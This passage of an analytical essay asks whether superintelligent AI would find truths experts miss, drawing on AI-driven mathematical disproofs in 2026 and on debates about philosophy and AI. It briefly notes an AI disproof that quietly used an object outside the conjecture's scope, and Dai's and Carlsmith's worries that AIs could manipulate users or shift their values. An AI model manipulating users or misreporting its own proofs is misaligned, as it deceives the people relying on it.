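A real superintelligence would have far more than three frames of video, because people have already recorded a huge number of measurements. Some of these may favour a theory that nobody has tested against them, and reasoning could then settle the question without new experiments. This is the strongest argument for expecting machines to make discoveries quickly.

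In other cases, more thought wouldn't help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster. Two superintelligences that knew the laws of the atmosphere perfectly might agree completely about next month's weather, but only by giving the same vague probabilities.

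Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. If a people left no writing and no descendants who speak their language, the sound of that language is probably lost, however clever the person or machine trying to reconstruct it.

Other evidence doesn't exist yet, and getting it takes time. To find out whether a drug given at 40 lets people live longer, researchers may have to wait decades, and thinking a million times faster wouldn't by itself shorten the wait. A superintelligence could shorten it by designing better trials, running many at once and finding early signs that predict the final result. But someone would still have to wait, at least once, to check that those signs predict longer life. Simulations help only where people or machines already know the relevant biology, because a simulation built on a wrong assumption gives wrong answers however many times it runs. Until the results are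 in, two equally capable machines could reasonably disagree about the drug.

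## What AI systems have found that experts had missed

Extra thought should produce results soonest in mathematics, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait decades for a drug trial or build a telescope. Mathematics also supplies most of the recent evidence on premise 3, the claim that a superintelligence would find the truths experts miss because it would be more able and less entrenched. Today's systems aren't superintelligences, but they have found a number of results before experts did. In each case, we can ask whether the experts missed the result because they were entrenched or because they lacked time or computing power.

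An AI system can find a better answer within a framework that experts already accept, or connect two bodies of work that nobody had put together. It could also produce a new framework that displaces an old one, which is what Mabrok hopes for. There are now many examples of better answers and a few of new connections, but no clear example of a new framework.

### Games and proteins

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Commentators at first thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Professionals have since adopted other moves that they used to consider premature, such as invading a corner very early. Habit probably kept them from these moves, since anyone could have tried them. But they also had no way to test a strange opening over thousands of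 high-quality games, as a program can.

People can learn some of the ideas that game programs use. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero that were rare in human games, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four did better on new positions afterwards. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the grandmasters could learn at least some of these ideas and hadn't come across them before.

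AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a different case. Biologists lacked a method that could learn from the many shapes laboratories had measured, and the computing power to run it, but they weren't attached to a wrong view of protein shapes. Mabrok himself counts better protein prediction as progress within the existing framework.

### A conjecture most specialists believed

Nine points spaced one inch apart in a row form 8 pairs that are exactly one inch apart, and nine points in a square grid with the same spacing form 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many such pairs are possible for a very large number of points, n.

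Erdős's own best arrangement was a grid with carefully chosen spacing. If neighbouring points are a fifth of an inch apart, each point well inside the grid has 12 partners exactly one inch away, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Finer grids can give each point more partners, but the number grows very slowly. For large enough n, the total number of pairs one inch apart stays below n^1.01, or n to any fixed power above 1. He conjectured that this was true of every arrangement. As OpenAI notes, people widely believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than the grid.

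In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved mathematicians wrong about Erdős's limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's construction starts with a lattice in many dimensions and flattens it onto the plane. As a simplified example, if each added dimension multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and doubled the number of partners one unit away from each point, f dimensions would give 1,000^f points with 2^f partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each of the n points would have about n^0.1 partners, making about n^1.1 pairs, which exceeds Erdős's limit.

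The real gain is much smaller. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, one explicit version of which has an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, who co-wrote the paper, has since improved the construction, and The Decoder reports that he puts the gain at roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

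Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But most had tried to prove the conjecture. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Other mathematicians had already proved a related conjecture that would follow from this one, and he took that as a sign that this one was also true.

Anyone who did look for a counterexample would have found discouraging results. Mathematicians can build grids like Erdős's in other number systems, but Sawin explains that taking larger and larger grids in any one system only gives Erdős's rate again. The improvement appears only if they limit the grid's extent in each dimension and keep adding dimensions. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of adding dimensions, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work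 out. The proof also needs a branch of number theory that few geometers know.

The mathematicians say experts missed the counterexample because of a mistaken belief, narrow specialisation and limited patience. The first two fit this report's definition of entrenchment, and none of the nine says that people lacked computing power. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. It is hard to know whether she is right, because they had all seen the answer by then. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed, warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

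The model may have had a useful bias of its own. Arul Shankar read its chain of thought, the working it wrote before answering, and found that most of it went into building a counterexample. He suggests that the model had good intuition, was willing to try long shots and was predisposed to attempt constructions. A system predisposed that way would do very well on false conjectures but waste a lot of effort on true ones. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts saw only an edited version of the working, so it is hard to say more about the model's bias.

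A second system later took a similar route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the model carried forward its partial results and failed attempts, and it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea. This mildly supports premise 4, that other superintelligences would find the same truths. But the two models' training data probably included much of the same mathematics, and the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had shown that it could be solved.

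### What patience can replace

Gowers offers a way to think about how much insight such a proof requires. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let her work out the rest, and write the hints as a string of k bits. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly

2^k + t,

where t is the time she needs once she has the hints. The 2^k is there because she could do without them by trying every possible string. If the hints take 10 bits, she has to try 1,024 strings, which a patient machine could easily do. At 60 bits there are about a billion billion, and patience no longer helps.

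He thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would have been short. The first is "look for a counterexample", which takes one bit but is worth more to somebody convinced that no counterexample exists. He guesses that experts would have needed much longer hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for the closely related distinct distances problem. He calls this wild speculation.

If Gowers is right, the model succeeded partly because it had little to lose by trying ideas that would probably fail. A mathematician with a few good decades of work ahead of her can sensibly skip those ideas, much as a physicist can sensibly decide not to switch frameworks. Gowers expects this explanation to become incomplete, because he thinks AI will soon solve many problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

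### Other conjectures that fell

The unit distance problem was one of several such cases. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that people claim to have disproved with AI in 2026. One is the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It says that if a rule moves every point in space using only addition and multiplication, and changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor, then another rule of the same type can undo the move. In July Levent Alpöge published an explicit rule for which this fails, and said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A counterexample like this is much easier to check than to find, because anyone can put the rule into an algebra program.

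Another claimed disproof, of the Connes rigidity conjecture, is allegedly invalid. The conjecture covers only certain groups (a type of algebraic object), and the AI system used one outside that class without saying so.

*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* also points out that AI does well here because refuting a conjecture takes only one example, while proving it means dealing with every case. A list of AI's successes will therefore contain an unusually high share of false conjectures, so it doesn't show that mathematicians are wrong about most of what they believe.

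### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Announced successes also don't show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured this by testing five models on 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

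OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. The original test cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra made between two and five full attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved.

Two of the five solutions showed that Erdős had been wrong. The older of these two problems, which dates from 1931, when he was 18, asks for a set of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. People had found sets in which this fraction was about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as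 anyone likes if the set is large enough.

The other disproof concerns colouring networks of points so that any two points joined by a line have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are sufficient if the finite parts come close enough. It solved the problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, using methods that Adamczewski and Bloom describe as elementary.

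A machine found the elementary argument six times out of six, so mathematicians probably did not miss it for lack of computing power. They may have spent their time trying to build the network that Erdős expected, though nobody has shown this. The other three solutions proved conjectures that Erdős had been right about but nobody had found the argument for.

Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They had identified three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of the colouring conjecture, based on what they call a superficial look.

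A test called First Proof gives some evidence that AI systems can also miss what experts find. Its problems came from mathematicians who had already found short proofs and kept them unpublished. In the second round, four AI systems attempted ten such problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. None of the systems found a proof that passed for the other three.

The results on the 68 conjectures were soon out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that the research organisation Epoch AI updates, reports that people or machines had solved 17 of them by October 29, 2026. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

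### OpenAI's October release

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers roughly one problem, the model produced publishable work on about one problem in eleven. That figure is only a rough guide, since OpenAI decided what was worth publishing.

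The claims in OpenAI's 722 AI-written math papers include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. They also include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

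Checking began to turn up errors within a day. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix proofs, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. These are the most trustworthy, provided that the Lean statement matches the original problem. The Connes case shows how a proof with valid steps can still fail this condition. People still have to read the arguments for the rest.

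Lean versions of proofs can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

The model used only three hours of computing per result, so its main advantage may have been that somebody ran it on 4,000 problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, says that a person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems. Experts may have missed many of the 372 results because too few of them were looking, in which case entrenchment had little to do with it.

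### Whether experts had missed them at all

Computing power mattered much more for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way. According to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which a person would need more than 700 years to read without a break. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean has checked the result, which gives mathematicians confidence that it is correct.

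It is less clear that experts had missed the solution. OpenAI says it started the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's models could have used data from Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough. They accuse the company of using their ideas, and OpenAI denies it. Whoever is right, if people were already close to the answer, the system's achievement was to reach it faster.

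Credit was also a problem with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August. The company first said that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Wood had the same complaint about the unit distance proof. A missing citation can make a model seem to have outdone a whole field when it had completed work that people had already begun.

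### New frameworks and narrower science

None of these results displaced a framework. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said of the unit distance proof that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The proof does connect two fields, using existing number theory to answer a question about points on a page, but geometers can accept it without giving up any of their methods. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories too, though solving listed problems doesn't test that ability. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as celebrated for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved.

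The Navier–Stokes result is awkward for Mabrok's view that science is stuck. He cited the problem as an example, suggesting that mathematicians found it so hard partly because the equations treat a fluid as continuous when it is made of molecules. OpenAI's system solved it while still treating fluids as continuous. He could reply that the proof supports him, because equations whose solutions can become infinite describe real fluids poorly. Both points seem fair. The system didn't need a new framework to solve the problem, but its proof did expose a limit of the existing one.

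Mabrok warns that AI could make existing frameworks harder to abandon. He gives no figures, but AI's record in mathematics partly fits his warning. Lists of open problems come from established fields, so a system that works through them gives nobody a reason to leave those fields.

But a solution can also lead mathematicians to work in new fields. Bloom expects the unit distance proof to prompt many number theorists to start looking at open problems in geometry. Litt thinks that specialisation has caused mathematicians to miss some good work, and a machine trained on every field is well placed to find it.

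The best evidence on the sciences as a whole comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) by Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues, who searched about 41 million papers for research that used AI. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet the AI-assisted papers as a group covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower than the rest, and engagement between researchers following up the same work was 22% lower. So AI may help each scientist's career while drawing scientists towards the same questions, perhaps because the tools work best where data is already plentiful.

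This only partly supports Mabrok's warning. The narrowing is small, and scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Most of the papers also used older tools that find patterns in data, which is very different from asking a model to work on a conjecture. Finally, the range of topics a field studies doesn't show whether its framework has improved, since it could adopt a better framework while studying fewer topics or keep the old one while studying many.

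AI could also narrow research by making people secretive. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. That would hurt new frameworks most, because they usually need years of work by several people before they can compete with the old ones.

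Mabrok proposes building AI systems to explore other frameworks. One would translate a body of results into a different formalism, for example from differential equations into principles about what nature minimises, to find out which difficulties remain. If a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades became easy in the new formalism, that would be much better evidence for his view than another solved conjecture, because it would show that the old framework had made the problem hard.

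## Philosophical questions that cannot be checked

When an AI system refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, mathematicians could check the proof and confirm that it was right. If a system claimed to have found the correct theory of ethics, philosophers could examine its arguments too, but they have been examining each other's arguments for more than two thousand years and still disagree about most of the big questions. This makes philosophy the hard case for premise 3, the claim that a superintelligence would find the truths that experts miss. Developers have no agreed list of right answers to train a system on, and there would be no agreed way to tell whether it had succeeded.

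### How divided philosophers are

The latest PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, gives a good picture of the disagreement. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer to a question.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
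|---|---|
| What makes an action right? | Good character (virtue ethics) 37%, duties (deontology) 32%, results (consequentialism) 31% |
| Are some moral claims true whatever anyone thinks? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything 59%; yes, but only if they don't 19%; no 11% |
| Does God exist? | No 67%, yes 19% |
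| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes 70%, no 19% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people surveyed replied, so those who did may not be typical. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to hide a consensus about what makes actions right.

Philosophers don't seem to be moving towards agreement quickly, either. Among those who had also answered an earlier survey in 2009, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points. Individuals may have changed their minds more than this suggests, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

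The last row of the table bears on premise 4, which says that other superintelligences would find the same truths. If the 70% are right, two superintelligences could have the same evidence, reason well and still disagree.

### Why arguments rarely settle the matter

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than scientists have about theirs. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven, but none of Russell's has an answer that everyone accepts.

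Chalmers argues that because philosophers agree less than scientists do, they also agree less on the truth. This inference would fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, so he assumes, reasonably, that scientists who converge are at least as likely to be right as philosophers who do.

His explanation is that philosophers can usually reject a premise without paying much for it. A chemist who denies a result that many laboratories have replicated loses credibility, but a philosopher who denies a plausible moral principle often just has a slightly surprising new view to defend. An example from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different populations, shows how this works. Suppose we can put a number on how well each person's life goes, with anything above zero worth living, and consider three worlds:

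- The small world has 10 billion people with excellent lives, at 100 each.
- The mixed world has the same 10 billion people at 101 each, and another 9,990 billion at 1 each.
- The large world has the same 10,000 billion people as the mixed world, but all of them are at 2.

The mixed world seems better than the small one, because the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. The large world seems better than the mixed one, because the total is much higher and everyone shares it equally. It follows that the large world is better than the small one. Most people find this very hard to accept, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called it the repugnant conclusion.

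A computer could check that these judgements conflict, but it couldn't determine which one to give up. Totalists accept that the large world is best because it has the highest total. Critical-level theorists who set the threshold for an extra life at 5 can say that the mixed world is worse than the small one because it adds trillions of lives below that threshold. Both views are consistent, and neither requires denying anything as certain as an axiom of arithmetic. Chalmers says that arguments in philosophy typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement".

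He does think that philosophers agree about many smaller matters, especially about which theories are wrong. His examples of wrong theories include the old one that knowledge is justified true belief. If you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you form a true belief about the time and have a good reason for it, but you don't seem to know the time. But the agreement on this example is weaker than he suggests, since 24% of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey still accepted or leaned towards the old theory.

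The reasons philosophers fail to converge matter a great deal for premise 3. Chalmers discusses seven possible reasons and thinks all of them may be partly right. A superintelligence could help with some of them. If philosophers are using the same word in different senses, it could sort out who means what. If they are loyal to their teachers, it might not share that loyalty. But if a question has no true answer, greater intelligence won't find one, and if a question is too far removed from any data, a superintelligence would have the same trouble as everyone else.

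Entrenchment is unlikely to be the main reason philosophers fail to converge. Chalmers agrees that careers and powerful figures influence which views are popular, but points out that they do so in science too, where people converge anyway. Something about philosophical questions must explain the difference, and he says nobody has a good account of what it is. A machine without a career would therefore remove only part of the problem.

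Some philosophers, including Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen, suspect that people aren't clever enough to answer these questions. Chalmers is undecided, but notes that if they are right, an intelligence explosion might produce beings clever enough to do so. This is the version of premise 3 that relies on ability alone.

### The case for optimism

Bentham's Bulldog gives 60% odds that AIs could in principle answer the major moral questions correctly, but he doesn't predict when. He is more confident that AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they didn't reach them. He rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students, and he would be surprised if future models couldn't overtake the best human philosophers.

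He gives three reasons for optimism. The first is that philosophers work mostly by thinking, so a fast machine wouldn't have to wait for experiments. He acknowledges that this is a reason to expect quick progress only if AIs turn out to be good at philosophy. But *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophers' output has grown over the long term without bringing agreement on the big questions.

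His second reason is that people already know things they can't verify. He is sure that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He thinks philosophers also know less obvious things, for example that the best population isn't always the one with the highest average welfare. (If it were, we could improve a world in which everyone was in agony by adding people whose agony was slightly milder.) Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, which seems to be a by-product of general intelligence. Developers could aim for it more directly, so he expects AIs to end up with more of it than people have.

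These examples don't all support him equally. We believe in the distant stars because our best physics gives no reason for them to stop existing when we lose sight of them, and people have tested that physics in other ways. Similarly, we don't believe in leprechauns because nothing anyone has observed suggests that they exist. A machine trained on checkable questions should do well on both. The claim about average welfare is a better test because it depends on a moral intuition, but nearly everyone shares that intuition, whereas much of philosophy concerns cases where people's intuitions differ.

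Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? He says one third. In the 2020 survey, 28% of those who answered agreed with him, 19% said one half, and the rest gave some other response. He may well be right, but many experts who have thought about the problem don't agree, so it is hard to use it as an example of what people know.

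The third reason is that a world with advanced AI would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour, and some of it could go into designing better ways to do philosophy. This seems plausible, since nobody has ever been able to put a million capable workers on the problem. But those workers would have to recognise a better method when they found one, and he accepts that this might require already knowing some of the answers.

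He also considers whether a machine that can't feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. He replies that AIs will probably pick up human intuitions from human text, and that people could build conscious AIs if only conscious beings can do this kind of philosophy. The first reply is awkward for him because he also expects a superintelligence to lack the usual human biases. Human text contains both the intuitions and the biases, and in ethics nobody has an independent way to tell them apart.

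### Starting points

The three worlds illustrate Bentham's Bulldog's worry that reflection might only make beliefs more consistent. Suppose two machines both think that adding worthwhile lives is good and that the large world is worse than the small one, but one machine is slightly more confident in the first judgement and the other in the second. Each notices that the judgements conflict and gives up the one it trusts less. After a thousand years of working out the consequences, each has a detailed and consistent theory. At most one of them is right, and the extra thought has made them disagree about more things.

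He replies that philosophy can't be only a matter of consistency, because people know things that consistency doesn't settle. It is consistent to believe that the universe came into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories and old-looking fossils, yet we know it didn't. This seems right, but it means that people know such things partly because of their starting points. A machine would need good starting points too, and Bentham's Bulldog can only say that the training that makes it superintelligent might happen to supply them.

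The same difficulty limits a more modest proposal. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros argue that AI tools could do as much for philosophy as writing did. Writing made philosophy far richer, but it didn't make philosophers agree. Some of the proposed tools would find objections a philosopher hadn't considered, or put her argument into formal logic to expose a gap. The most ambitious would take thousands of philosophical claims and work out which sets of them are consistent. That would be very useful, and would probably rid a philosopher of some false beliefs. But there would be many consistent sets, and she would still have to choose between them.

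### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, is much more pessimistic. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He then lists the ways he knows of in which this might happen:

1. People answer the important questions themselves and program the answers into the AI.
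2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of people.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress for a while, perhaps for thousands or millions of years, and people use the time to work on philosophy.
5. AIs do what their users want, and enough users care about philosophy to get the questions answered eventually.

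Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with each. The first two require progress that people have so far failed to make. The fourth requires worldwide cooperation. The fifth sounds the easiest, but the AIs might change their users' values, by accident or because somebody wanted them to, before the users had worked out what those values should be.

His argument is about whether a superintelligence would be good at philosophy by the time that mattered, not whether it could ever do philosophy. Companies earn more from a system that can write software than from one that can tell a good argument about ethics from a merely persuasive one, so they may put most of their effort into technical skills. The machine's philosophical ability could then lag further behind its technical ability than a person's does. People couldn't easily ask the machine to fix this, because working out how philosophical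 reasoning works is itself a philosophical problem.

One person who replied to Dai suspected instead that machines may have more room to improve on us in philosophy than in technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, but called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Another asked whether we need to answer all these questions to get a pretty good future, or only to get the best possible one. Dai concedes there is a significant chance that we will get lucky and the questions won't matter so much, but he doesn't want to rely on it.

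Bentham's Bulldog and Dai mostly differ over whether philosophical ability comes with general intelligence. If it does, as evolution's example might suggest, developers will get it without trying. If it needs special training, they will have to find a way to train it without knowing the right answers.

### Being able and being disposed

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, considers how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. For example, people have a reasonable grasp of honesty in ordinary conversation, but they may not know what it requires of a machine that can predict exactly how each listener will react. He calls the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection "human-like philosophy", and he separates two things a machine would need: the ability to do this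 kind of philosophy and the disposition to do it instead of some other kind.

Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently advanced machine would, by default, be better than people at predicting how people would extend their own concepts, much as a good biographer can predict what her subject would have thought of some later event. He worries more about whether the machine would be disposed to reason as people would. It might know what they would conclude after long reflection and still reason in its own way.

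This matters most when the machine can't settle the question by asking. In one of his examples, an AI is trying to avoid manipulating someone and has to work out what counts as manipulation. It can predict that her answer will depend on how it words the question. This is plausible, since the order of the cases was enough to change philosophers' answers about the boxcar. Any wording the AI picks will influence her answer, so it needs some understanding of manipulation before it asks.

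Carlsmith also suggests that some of this philosophy may be specific to humans. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, but people could still care a great deal about extending it in their own way. Teaching a machine to do philosophy would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. People also reflect in different ways, so somebody would have to decide whose way the machine should learn.

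If Carlsmith is right, premises 3 and 4 need changing for these questions. A machine could still notice something the experts had missed, but that would be a fact about what people would think after more reflection, not a truth that any intelligent being would reach. Two superintelligences developed in different "cultures" could disagree without either having made a mistake. How much of ethics is like this depends on whether there are moral truths, which Carlsmith leaves open.

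He is less alarmed than Dai about the consequences. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives, and people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. He would first build AIs that reliably avoid the obvious harms, then use them to help with the harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because those early AIs would already be able to manipulate the people working with them.

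Carlsmith expects ethics to be unusually hard to train for, even compared with other subjects where feedback is scarce. If somebody argues that a new technology will be safe, people can at least test similar arguments about past technologies. In ethics, they can observe which views people come to agree on, but they can't check whether those views are correct.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog describes two methods for training or choosing AI philosophers without an answer key. One, which he calls the escalating ladder, relies on the fact that people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Most philosophers couldn't have written Parfit's books, but they can see how good they are. The method works like this:

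1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, trying to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the people who graded them.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which becomes somewhat better again.
4. The process repeats for as long as each generation can recognise work better than its own.

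If this worked, people would have to judge only the bottom rung, where they are competent. But mistakes could build up. Suppose the judges at each of ten rungs have a 95% chance of favouring systems that reason better over systems that are only more persuasive. If the rungs are independent, the chance that the judges do this at all ten is about 60%. A later generation might catch an earlier mistake, but it would have learned what good philosophy looks like from judges who had made that mistake.

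It is also hard to grade reasoning without grading conclusions. A totalist might think a system reasons badly if it gives up the idea that adding worthwhile lives is good, while a critical-level theorist might call the change good judgement. Even perfectly fair judges might not push the systems towards a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal follower of Kant might be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case greater competence could lead to either view. He compares philosophy with biology, where anyone competent enough can see that evolution is true, and presumes that anyone competent enough at philosophy could likewise see which moral theory is true. But biologists relied on fossils and breeding experiments as well as competence.

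### Models as judges of arguments

The ladder can work only if models can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. The researchers then compared the models' scores with the experts'.

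One position claims to derive what somebody ought to do from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true, and a critique that said so got 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

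Models that were more capable overall tended to agree more with the experts, which gives Bentham's Bulldog some support. But letting the models reason at length before answering usually didn't help, although such reasoning has brought rapid progress in mathematics and programming. Perhaps the models had learned to reason toward checkable answers, and this didn't carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Cooper and colleagues found that Claude's mistake, reaching the wrong conclusion without thinking very hard, was fairly typical. They also found that showing models worked examples could make them more thorough.

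The results are limited because one person, Emery Cooper, rated almost all the critiques, and the researchers ranked models by their agreement with her. A model could also have scored well by recognising style, since most critiques written by models were weak and nearly all the long ones written by the researchers were strong. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the experts' marks for the Aunt Dahlia critiques were very close, even though philosophers have argued for centuries about whether facts alone can imply an "ought". Cooper and colleagues think such agreement is common, and that people agree more easily about an argument than about the conclusion it supports.

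Two newer tests also don't need a right answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly best option and scores how well a model defends its verdict against a series of critical questions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them to cases. This matters in practice because judges who hold different theories can reach different verdicts from the same statutes. Philosophers are split almost evenly on one of these theories, legal positivism, which says that what the law is doesn't depend on whether it is morally good. A model could apply positivism and its rivals flawlessly without being able to determine which is true.

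### Shulman's competition

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the most promising method may be one he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. It uses checkable questions to choose a machine for the others:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simplicity, and a third to fitting the data closely.
2. The AIs answer questions that people can check, in fields such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
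3. People identify the rules of reasoning that did best.
4. They put the unverifiable questions to the AIs that follow those rules, and trust the answers.

This competition has an advantage over the ladder because answers are scored against what actually happens, and no persuasive argument can change the score. It would eliminate some bad ways of reasoning. For example, a machine that gave too little weight to simplicity would predict that emeralds will turn blue at some future date, and its forecasts would be terrible. But the competition can distinguish between two sets of rules only if they lead to different results on checkable questions.

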